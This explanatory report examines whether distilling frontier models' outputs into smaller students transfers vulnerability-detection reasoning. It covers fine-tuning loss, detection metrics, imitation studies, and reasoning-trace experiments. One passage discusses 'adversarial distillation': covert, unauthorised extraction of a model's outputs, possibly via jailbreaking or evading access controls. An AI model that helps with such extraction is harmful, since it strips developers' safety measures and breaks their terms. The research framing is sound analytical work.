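# Whether fine-tuning on a frontier model's outputs transfers its specialised reasoning, tested on security tasks

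## How distillation works and what security tasks demand

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong language model, the teacher, and trains a weaker and usually smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. In older machine-learning work, the student learned from the teacher's internal probabilities. The researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that, for language models, the word now loosely covers any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one. Companies use distillation to make smaller versions of their own large models, and research groups with little money use it to build specialist models.

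How distillation works is clearer than what the student learns from it. The student may pick up the teacher's writing style, some of its knowledge, its way of working through a problem, or the ability to get the problem right. It can also pick up the style without that ability, as a 2023 study of models imitating ChatGPT argued. The more optimistic *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes capabilities moving from teacher to student "with minimal performance loss". Security work is a good test because a report on a piece of code can read like an expert's and still be wrong, and someone can check it against the code.

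In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write step-by-step explanations of why tens of thousands of C and C++ functions were or were not vulnerable, then fine-tuned five open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on the results. The fine-tuned models learned the form of these explanations, so given a new function, each writes out an argument and then a verdict. One of them, Qwen3-8B, flagged 49% of the vulnerable functions in a test set. It also flagged 43% of the functions whose flaw the developers had already fixed, so its verdicts depended only slightly on whether the flaw was there.

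### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first collects prompts, which for a security model are pieces of code with a question attached. For *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find vulnerabilities. They chose code that covered many entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. The code ranged from short functions in a synthetic test suite to long ones from real projects, and included some cases where the flaw runs across several files. They also included repaired versions of vulnerable functions, so that the student would have to learn to tell the two apart.

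Next the teacher writes its responses, and developers differ in how much help they give it. Nie and colleagues used two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and expected some of their answers to be wrong. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the true label, the CWE entry with its official description, the project name and the developer's commit message, and asked it to argue from these. *VulReaD* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher writes two analyses of every function, one from the true label as a good example and one from the opposite label as a bad example. An explanation written from a known answer is more likely to be correct, but it is a justification and may skip the searching that an analyst without the commit message would have to do, which is arguably the part the student most needs.

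The next step is filtering, usually by rejection sampling, which keeps only the outputs whose final answer is correct. Nie and colleagues consider this especially important in security, because a small base model has too little knowledge of vulnerabilities to withstand errors in its training data. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so they also wrote guidance on the CWEs that the teachers often got wrong and gave it to the teachers as an extra instruction. When only two verdicts are possible, a correct one is weak evidence of correct reasoning, because a teacher that guesses and supplies a plausible argument will still pass the filter half the time.

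Last, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the student to predict each response token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. To save memory, many studies use LoRA, which freezes the student's original weights and trains only a small add-on to them. Some developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

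For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity that SFT minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token given everything before it. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. Nothing in the formula depends on what the token is for. In a 400-token report ending in the word "vulnerable", the verdict is one term out of 400, and a "however" that the student failed to predict costs exactly as much as a wrong variable name to which the student gave the same probability.

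*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that this is a defect because only a small fraction of tokens decide whether an answer is right. It counts a token as decisive if replacing it with a different one makes the final answer wrong. Replacing "calculate" with "determine", for example, does not. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) draws a similar line between "capability" tokens, such as code and numbers, and "style" tokens, such as "wait" and "but". It says that learning the teacher's style is generally harmless for a raw base model but causes problems for a student that already has its own reasoning style. For such a student, it proposes that the teacher write the capability tokens and the student write the style tokens.

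Although the loss weights all tokens equally, some influence the student more than others. A token's influence during training is proportional to one minus the probability the student already gives it. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so their influence soon shrinks, and most of what remains comes from tokens the student finds hard. Some of those carry substance, such as which variable lacks a check, while others reflect the teacher's arbitrary choice of words. There is therefore reason to expect the student to learn style first, though it may learn substance later.

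Distillation faces a harder limit when the teacher's computation never appears in the text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can solve some arithmetic problems better if it first writes out filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-235B, on such filler sequences. The student learned to reproduce the filler and its accuracy improved, but it improved just as much when the student wrote no filler, so the computation the teacher did while writing filler had not transferred. Filler is an extreme case, since an ordinary explanation carries some information about how to reach the answer, though how much probably varies by task.

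### What a proprietary teacher gives away

Someone who holds a teacher's weights can train a student on its full probability distribution over next tokens, or on its internal activations. A customer of a proprietary model normally gets little more than text. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer, but OpenAI does not expose the raw trace, according to its developer documentation page *Reasoning models*. Customers can ask for a summary of the reasoning instead. The explanations in the study by Huang and colleagues are neither traces nor summaries of them, since GPT-5.4 wrote them on request when it already had the answer.

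The terms of closed services also generally forbid customers to build competing language models from the outputs, though according to Lambert in Interconnects the companies have rarely enforced this. An open-weight teacher, one whose weights anyone can download, removes the technical obstacle and usually the contractual one, which probably explains why so many academic studies use one. Besides DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the teachers include Qwen2.5-32B in *VulReaD* and Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter student to explain flaws in blockchain programs and recommend repairs. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) is one exception, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The evidence on distilling security reasoning therefore comes mostly from teachers that are weaker than the frontier models people worry about,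 but whose reasoning is fully visible.

Definitions of adversarial distillation vary. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes it from authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. The Forum says adversarial distillation often involves malicious actors who have covert or indirect access to the teacher and get only its outputs, frequently in breach of the developer's terms, and that they may gain its capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) applies the term to any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reserves it for extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction.

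Lambert objects to the related phrase "distillation attacks". He argues that the offence is jailbreaking and evading access controls, and that the phrase discredits a standard technique. He has a point about the mechanics, because authorised and adversarial distillation differ in permission and access but can use an identical fine-tuning step. A controlled study of authorised distillation is therefore informative about the adversarial kind, provided its student trains on material that an outsider could get.

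### The share of the gap closed

A student that improves after distillation may still be far behind its teacher. A simple way to express this is the share of the gap closed, the student's gain divided by the lead the teacher had at the start:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{distilled student} - \text{original student}}{\text{teacher} - \text{original student}}$$

Suppose the student scores 30 on a test and the teacher scores 80. If the student scores 45 after distillation, it has closed 15 points of the 50-point gap, or 30%. Reporting only that the student's score rose by 50% would be accurate but would make distillation look much more effective.

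The measure needs all three scores on the same test, taken under the same conditions, and studies often lack one of them. For instance, if a teacher was given the answers before writing its explanations, those explanations don't show how often it would have been right unaided. The measure is also unreliable when the teacher is barely ahead, since a small denominator can turn noise into a large percentage, and it exceeds 100% if the student overtakes the teacher. It is even harder to apply to commercial models. CNAS points out that measuring what distillation contributed to a Chinese developer's model would require training the same baseline twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the baseline nor the data.

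### Five levels of security task

"Finding vulnerabilities" covers tasks of very different difficulty. The simplest is labelling a single function as vulnerable or safe. Most benchmarks use this task because it is easy to score, but random guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced test.

Naming the CWE is harder because there are many candidates. Common ones in C code include the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and the NULL dereference (CWE-476), where it follows a pointer that points nowhere. Nie and colleagues trained their model to give the CWE along with the verdict because it helps the people who prioritise and repair the flaw.

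Explaining the cause means identifying which value is wrong, how it gets there and why no earlier check stops it. Human reviewers want this explanation from a report. It is also the task where a student model can most easily seem competent just by writing fluently, because scoring an explanation requires an expert reader or another language model, and tone may influence either. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-plus to compare their students' faulty arguments with the reference explanations. They caution against treating the result, which describes the students' text, as a direct measurement of what happens inside the models.

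Confirming the flaw with a test doesn't depend on human judgment. The model has to produce an input that makes the program misbehave, and running the program on that input shows whether it does, regardless of how well the model writes.

At the last level, the model uses tools to work through a whole project. The relevant code may be spread over many files, and nobody has marked the function to look at. Nie and colleagues built a system for this that uses CodeQL, a program-analysis tool, to fetch the call paths and related functions around each target, then passes them to the model for judgement. Success depends on retrieval and on many decisions in sequence, so a student model could label single functions well and still be of little use here.

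### Pairs, and how to score a detector

Even at the first level, a good test can separate reasoning from guesswork. For example, a function might copy a message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the message's length, and the patch might add one line that rejects messages longer than 64 bytes. The two versions form a vulnerable-patched pair, and a detector that has learned only what risky buffer code looks like will flag both. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states that a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one.

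Many studies take their pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ code introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). The two halves of a PrimeVul pair share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025). When the dataset came out, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, did no better on the pairs than random guessing.

Scoring starts from four counts. Here are two imaginary detectors, each run on 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions:

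| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 97 | 60 |
| Vulnerable, missed | 3 | 40 |
| Patched, flagged | 94 | 30 |
| Patched, cleared | 6 | 70 |
| Recall | 97% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 94% | 30% |
| Precision | 51% | 67% |
| F1 | 67% | 63% |
| Discrimination | 3 points | 30 points |

Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe code that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged code that is vulnerable. F1, the figure that papers quote most often, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Discrimination is recall minus the false positive rate, and it is zero for any detector that flags code without regard to the flaw. Detector A has the higher F1 because it flags nearly everything, but only Detector B does much to distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code.

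Detector A is close to a real case. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on labels without explanations from GPT-5.4, using unrelated functions as the safe examples. On vulnerable-patched code, the model had a recall of 97.5%, a false positive rate of 94.4% and an F1 of 72.7%. About 56% of the functions in their paired dataset are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would get an F1 of about 72%.

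The choice of metric matters just as much for the version of Qwen3-8B that did learn from GPT-5.4's explanations. After fine-tuning, the share of vulnerable functions it flagged rose from 28.2% to 49.3%, and the share of patched functions it flagged rose from 24.8% to 43.0%. Its F1 rose from 38.4% to 54.3%, while its discrimination rose from 3.4 points to 6.4. Most of the apparent improvement came from flagging more functions of both kinds.

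## Copying the style of answers without the ability behind them

A student model can learn to write like its teacher while its verdicts barely improve, as happened with Qwen3-8B. Here, surface style means the properties of an answer that someone could measure without knowing whether it is right, such as its tone, layout, length and confidence. Task competence means how often the model is right on new cases, including cases built so that style and shortcuts do not help.

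A researcher can distinguish style from competence by measuring both before and after distillation. If the student's answers become more like the teacher's but its accuracy on new cases does not change, it has learned only style. It has gained competence if its accuracy rises on a test that gives no credit for form. The test should also accept a correct answer in any format, because otherwise a student can gain or lose points just by changing its format.

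### The 2023 study of ChatGPT imitators

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on text from ChatGPT, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The models involved are long obsolete, but the study still shapes how people think about distillation.

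The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. For broad imitation, the researchers gathered ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online: about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public comparison dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

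About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

On benchmarks, however, broad imitation left the students' accuracy flat or lowered it, and more data did not help. This held for exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), short factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming problems (HumanEval). The 2024 conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, added school mathematics (GSM8K), with the same result.

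Meanwhile the students' style moved quickly towards ChatGPT's. The last column below compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling:

| | LLaMA before | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
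| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change came within the first 20 million tokens. For example, when asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, both ChatGPT and the best student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's answer described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic.

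Moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding data. Benchmark accuracy and ratings both rose steadily from the 1.5-billion-parameter student to the 13-billion one. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in pretraining data as well as size. The researchers acknowledge using size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

They also tried imitation aimed at a single task. For factual questions, they took ten examples from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar questions with short answers. For summarisation, in the conference version, they had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages and tested the students on news articles. The scores were as follows, with the share of the gap closed calculated from them:

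| Task and student | No imitation | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT | Gap closed by targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | 36% |
| Factual questions, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Summarisation, 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40% |
| Summarisation, 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 50% |

### Does the argument hold?

Gudibande and colleagues used these results to argue against imitation. Raters reward style, so they overrate the student models, whose scores barely change on benchmarks outside the imitation data. In the researchers' view, a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, which a little fine-tuning cannot replace. They conclude that developers of open models should improve their base models instead of imitating closed ones.

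The crowd workers' ratings fit the claim that raters reward style, but don't establish it. They rated general requests, on which the students may have improved, since plain LLaMA often failed to follow instructions. The 70% figure also counts ties. A rater who saw no difference between two answers, called a tie 40% of the time and split the rest evenly would produce the same figure. Matching ChatGPT's style would therefore have been enough to reach 70% with raters who couldn't check the content.

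Later evidence from human voters suggests that style has a modest effect on which answers people prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, they found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The increase in odds fell to 11% once they also adjusted for length and language. They could not tell whether the bold text caused the votes, and length is especially hard to interpret because a longer answer may be more complete. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but there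 was no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability better.

Language models used as judges may be easier to sway. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judge models gave each answer an overall score and separate scores for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The paper reports that the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score and that the judges ranked a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4. The same judge gave both scores, though, so it may have marked up the style of answers it already preferred. Either way, this is a problem for security reports, because the style score then carries no independent information about whether the flaw is real.

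The study found that scores barely changed on knowledge, coding and mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, but summarisation was an exception. Broad imitation closed 37% of the 7-billion-parameter student's gap on summarisation, almost as much as the 200,000 targeted summaries did. The summarisation score counts words shared with a reference summary, so a student might raise it partly by learning to write in the expected form.

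Gudibande and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's scores on factual questions fell because the conversational training data from ChatGPT conflicts with the format of the benchmarks. It seems unlikely that this training erased a quarter of the facts LLaMA could recall. Natural Questions counts only an exact match with a short reference answer, so a student trained to give conversational answers may lose points for facts it can still recall. If this explains the lower scores, some of the benchmarks meant to measure competence were also measuring style, and the study may somewhat overstate how little the students could do.

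**Ability comes mainly from pretraining.** This idea is now known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. In its usual form, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that researchers have disagreed about it partly because nobody defined it precisely. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to get a given score from it:

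$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program with access to the model's weights $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program can include a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or a small add-on to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

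They applied this to mathematics, translation and instruction following, using open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes of added information was enough for strong performance. Pretraining first made strong scores possible, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the same performance took a far shorter program. The true minimum is impossible to compute, so all these lengths are upper bounds, and someone may find shorter programs for the pretrained models.

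This supports the premise in that pretraining does seem to supply most of the material, but weakens it because an ability that takes gigabytes to unlock is of little use to anyone who doesn't have them. Critics of the hypothesis similarly argue that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares aligned models with base models that received only the superficial part of alignment, and concludes that this part accounts for much of the effect, particularly on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

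The conclusion that imitation is a poor shortcut holds best for the case the study tested, a weak base model trained on a modest amount of general chat. The researchers note that their data was around a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set, and that they tried neither reinforcement learning nor more selective ways of collecting data. The advice to build a better base model is also of limited help to a university group that can afford fine-tuning but not pretraining. The researchers later softened their wording. They called imitation "a false promise" in the first version, but accepted in the conference version that it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

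### Tasks that the data covers well

The part of the study that matters most for security is its exception for targeted imitation. A dataset of vulnerability analyses falls under that exception because it is much closer to the 6,000 factual questions than to the general chat. The 2023 result therefore does not prove that distilling security skills must fail.

However, the exception is weaker than it looks, because it isn't clear what the targeted students learned. The six thousand training questions can cover only a tiny fraction of the facts tested. The students probably gained mostly by learning to give short, direct answers from knowledge they already had. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning in general this way. A control student trained on human-written answers to similar questions would have shown whether ChatGPT contributed anything beyond the format.

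If a base model has already learned enough about C to spot a missing length check, a few thousand vulnerability-detection examples might be enough to bring that ability out. Otherwise, it may learn only what reports about missing checks look like. Qwen3-8B gained little from GPT-5.4's explanations even though they were aimed at the task, so training data that covers the task well does not guarantee a large improvement.

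Within weeks of the imitation study, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft replied in *Orca* (2023) that earlier student models had learned style because they had been trained on little except bare answers. They therefore had the teacher explain its steps, and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student on about 5 million ChatGPT responses and then 1 million from GPT-4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, but remained well behind GPT-4.

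Orca is good evidence that a 13-billion-parameter student can learn much more from a teacher than the models in the 2023 study did, but weaker evidence that explanations were the reason. Orca was trained on dozens of times more examples than the ChatGPT imitators, and its prompts came from a large collection of academic tasks, which resemble reasoning benchmarks far more than shared chat logs do. This better coverage could account for part of the gain. Later work took training on explanations much further by using long reasoning traces.

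### When a new style hides an old ability

Copying a teacher model's style can reduce a student's performance, in addition to making the student look more capable than it is. This is partly because a reasoning model's style includes tone, layout and working habits such as how often it stops to reconsider.

Fine-tuning can almost completely replace a student model's reasoning habits with its teacher's. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry traces written by Kimi K3. Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before training and in 12.6% afterwards, close to Kimi K3's 10.6%. Kimi K3 had seen the recorded answer and had instructions to be concise, which may be why it rarely backtracked. Security datasets whose teachers see the true label could also teach students to backtrack rarely.

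In several experiments in 2026, researchers fine-tuned student models on other models' answers to general chat prompts, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on multiple-choice questions and instruction following mostly held up, but some students did much worse on mathematics problems that require long working, even when the teacher was stronger than the student. Briefly retraining the students on answers they had written before the fine-tuning usually reversed most of the loss, although those answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks. So little unrelated data could hardly have retaught the mathematics, which suggests that the students still had the ability and the style copied from the teacher was interfering with it.

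De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured this in a larger student in a follow-up, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Qwen3-32B scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training on about 10,000 reasoning traces and responses that Claude Opus had written from a particular philosophical viewpoint, it scored 48%. Further training on its own generic answers brought it back to 71%.

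They also found that developers could prevent most of the loss by mixing 2,956 of the student's own generic answers into the data from the start. The student then averaged 69% over three runs. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead, the student scored 39% in a single run, against 72% with its own answers. In smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter student, text from a related Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own, while text from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did more. This suggests that unfamiliar style causes the harm, although the teachers differed in other ways too.

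In another run, the fine-tuned student produced a readable final answer only about 71% of the time, compared with 98% for the original model, so many of its lost points came from never finishing. But de la Fuente and Conmy found that the student was also less accurate on the questions it did finish, which means unfinished answers don't explain the whole drop. On MMLU, they found no clear difference between training on another model's text and training on the student's own, so the effect doesn't extend to every test.

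Some losses may be ordinary forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average while improving the trained skills. In one case, mathematics accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. A low score could mean that an ability is gone or merely hard to elicit, and telling which requires an attempt to recover it, like the one on Qwen3-32B.

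Recovery is also limited as evidence, because it shows that the student kept its own ability but not whether it gained any of the teacher's. The method from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, in which the student writes the style tokens and the teacher writes the rest, comes closer to testing that. The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers trained the student on answers to programming problems and tested it on OJBench, a set of competition problems. Its score before training was 18.75%. This fell to 8.73% after training on answers written entirely by the teacher, but rose to 25.43% when the student wrote the style tokens, even though the teacher still wrote about 78% of the tokens.

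The training data here covered the tested task, so this result also complicates the 2023 study's lesson that targeted imitation works. A student model that already reasons well can get worse even at the task it is being trained for. Part of the difference may come from length rather than style, because the mixed traces were shorter and GPT-OSS-120B often needed more than the 40,000 tokens allowed. The effect also depends on the student. A larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved slightly after training on the teacher's unmodified text, and the base version of Qwen3-8B also improved.

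If a security student scores poorly after distillation, the developer can investigate by briefly retraining it on its own earlier answers to general prompts and repeating the test. If the score returns only to its original level, the student has probably gained little beyond the teacher's style. If it rises above that level on code the student has never seen, some of the teacher's competence may have transferred.

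## Whether reasoning traces teach new abilities or bring out existing ones

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write long traces in which they plan, try an approach, check it and go back when it fails. Student models trained on such traces improved far more than the models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT, at least in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether they learned new abilities or only began to use ones they already had.

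A reasoning trace could give the student model new knowledge, teach it a way to structure its work, or make it more likely to use knowledge it already has. For example, a trace about a C function that enlarges a block of memory with `realloc` may include the fact that a failed `realloc` returns NULL and leaves the old block allocated. It may demonstrate a method, such as listing every allocation, following each one to the point where the program frees it, and backtracking after a missed path. Or the student may already have all of this knowledge but normally answer too quickly to use it, in which case the training mostly makes it apply that knowledge, an effect researchers call elicitation.

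Experiments can partly distinguish whether traces teach facts, teach a way of structuring reasoning, or only elicit an existing ability. If the facts matter, falsifying them should remove the benefit. If the structure matters, shuffling the steps should remove the benefit even when every fact is kept. If the traces only elicit an existing ability, a small number of them should be enough, and the student model should sometimes reach the right answer before fine-tuning when given many attempts. Structure and elicitation are the hardest to separate, because a student that learns to check its work will also use more of its existing knowledge.

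The many-attempts test also needs a task on which lucky guesses are rare, such as contest mathematics, where an answer can be any of a thousand integers. It fails when the task is to give a yes-or-no verdict on a function, because a student model that guesses at random will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

### Large gains from fine-tuning alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did the most to change opinion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them, without any reinforcement learning (RL). It also ran RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's traces, to see whether the model could get as far on its own. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

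| Model | AIME 2024 (contest maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B model trained with RL instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

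The smallest student solved three times as many contest problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, where random guessing scores 25%. The science questions need specialist knowledge, while contest problems need ingenuity and care but few facts beyond the school syllabus. This pattern is consistent with traces teaching how to work through a problem more readily than they teach facts, although a training set heavy in mathematics could also produce it.

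The comparison with RL, however, suggests that reasoning traces do more than bring out existing abilities. RL reinforces attempts that succeed, so it is well suited to bringing out what a model can already do some of the time. Yet the distilled model beat the RL-trained one by almost 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. R1's traces apparently provided something that the 32B model's own RL run did not produce, though a longer or better run might have.

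An ability that looks native to a recent base model may partly come from earlier, accidental distillation. DeepSeek says that the web data used to pretrain its own base model included many answers written by OpenAI models. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so at least some reasoning ability can develop without exposure to traces from reasoning models.

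### A thousand traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that reasoning traces bring out existing abilities, in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They then cut the set to 1,000 by removing badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and by sampling across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

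Fine-tuning on the thousand traces raised the student's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Its teacher scored 60.0%, so this closed 70% of the gap. Training on all 59,000 traces raised the score to 53.3%, but the uncertainty range for the difference ran from 13 points worse than the small set to 20 points better. Only 53.6% of the thousand traces reached the right answer, according to the researchers' automatic grading. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that the ability to reason was present from pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the claim more firmly, saying the result reveals that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

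Another result supports their view. When the student was about to stop reasoning, the researchers kept it going by adding the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its answer. This raised its best AIME score to 56.7% with no further training, but the test has only 30 problems, so the improvement is two more correct answers.

The effect of trace selection is harder to explain as pure elicitation. A random thousand traces gave 36.7%, while a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the original model. If the traces only brought out an existing ability, it is odd that selection matters so much. Perhaps hard problems produce traces with more planning and correction for the student to copy, in which case the difference would come from the traces' structure.

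A thousand traces also produced weaker results than DeepSeek got from 800,000. If we take the s1 team's scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a rough starting point, DeepSeek's 32B student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME and 58% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek used a stronger teacher as well as more data, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Either way, fine-tuning could improve the student more than the thousand traces did.

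### Corrupting the content or the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, directly tested how the content and structure of reasoning traces affect training. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, made several damaged versions, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. They damaged the content by replacing digits at random, deleting sentences containing words such as "wait", or substituting traces that ended in a wrong answer. They damaged the structure by having another model split each trace into steps, then shuffling the steps, deleting some, or replacing some with steps from other problems.

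The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The last column, calculated from them, compares each student's gain with the 9.6 points that intact traces produced:

| Traces used for training | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 | – |
| Intact and correct | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
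| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | none |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | none |
| 67% of steps from other problems | 52.0 | none |

Damaging the structure of the traces clearly did more harm. Over 92% of answers from students trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" when there was nothing yet to reconsider, so these students had picked up the style of reasoning without the competence. Students trained on steps from other problems would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Every inserted step came from a trace with a correct answer, so these students lacked a connection from one step to the next.

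Li, Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the content of individual steps has minimal impact seems too strong, because training on traces with wrong answers reduced the gain by about a third, and heavily corrupting the digits reduced it by almost half. The exact shares are unreliable, though. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences did slightly more harm than removing all of them, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

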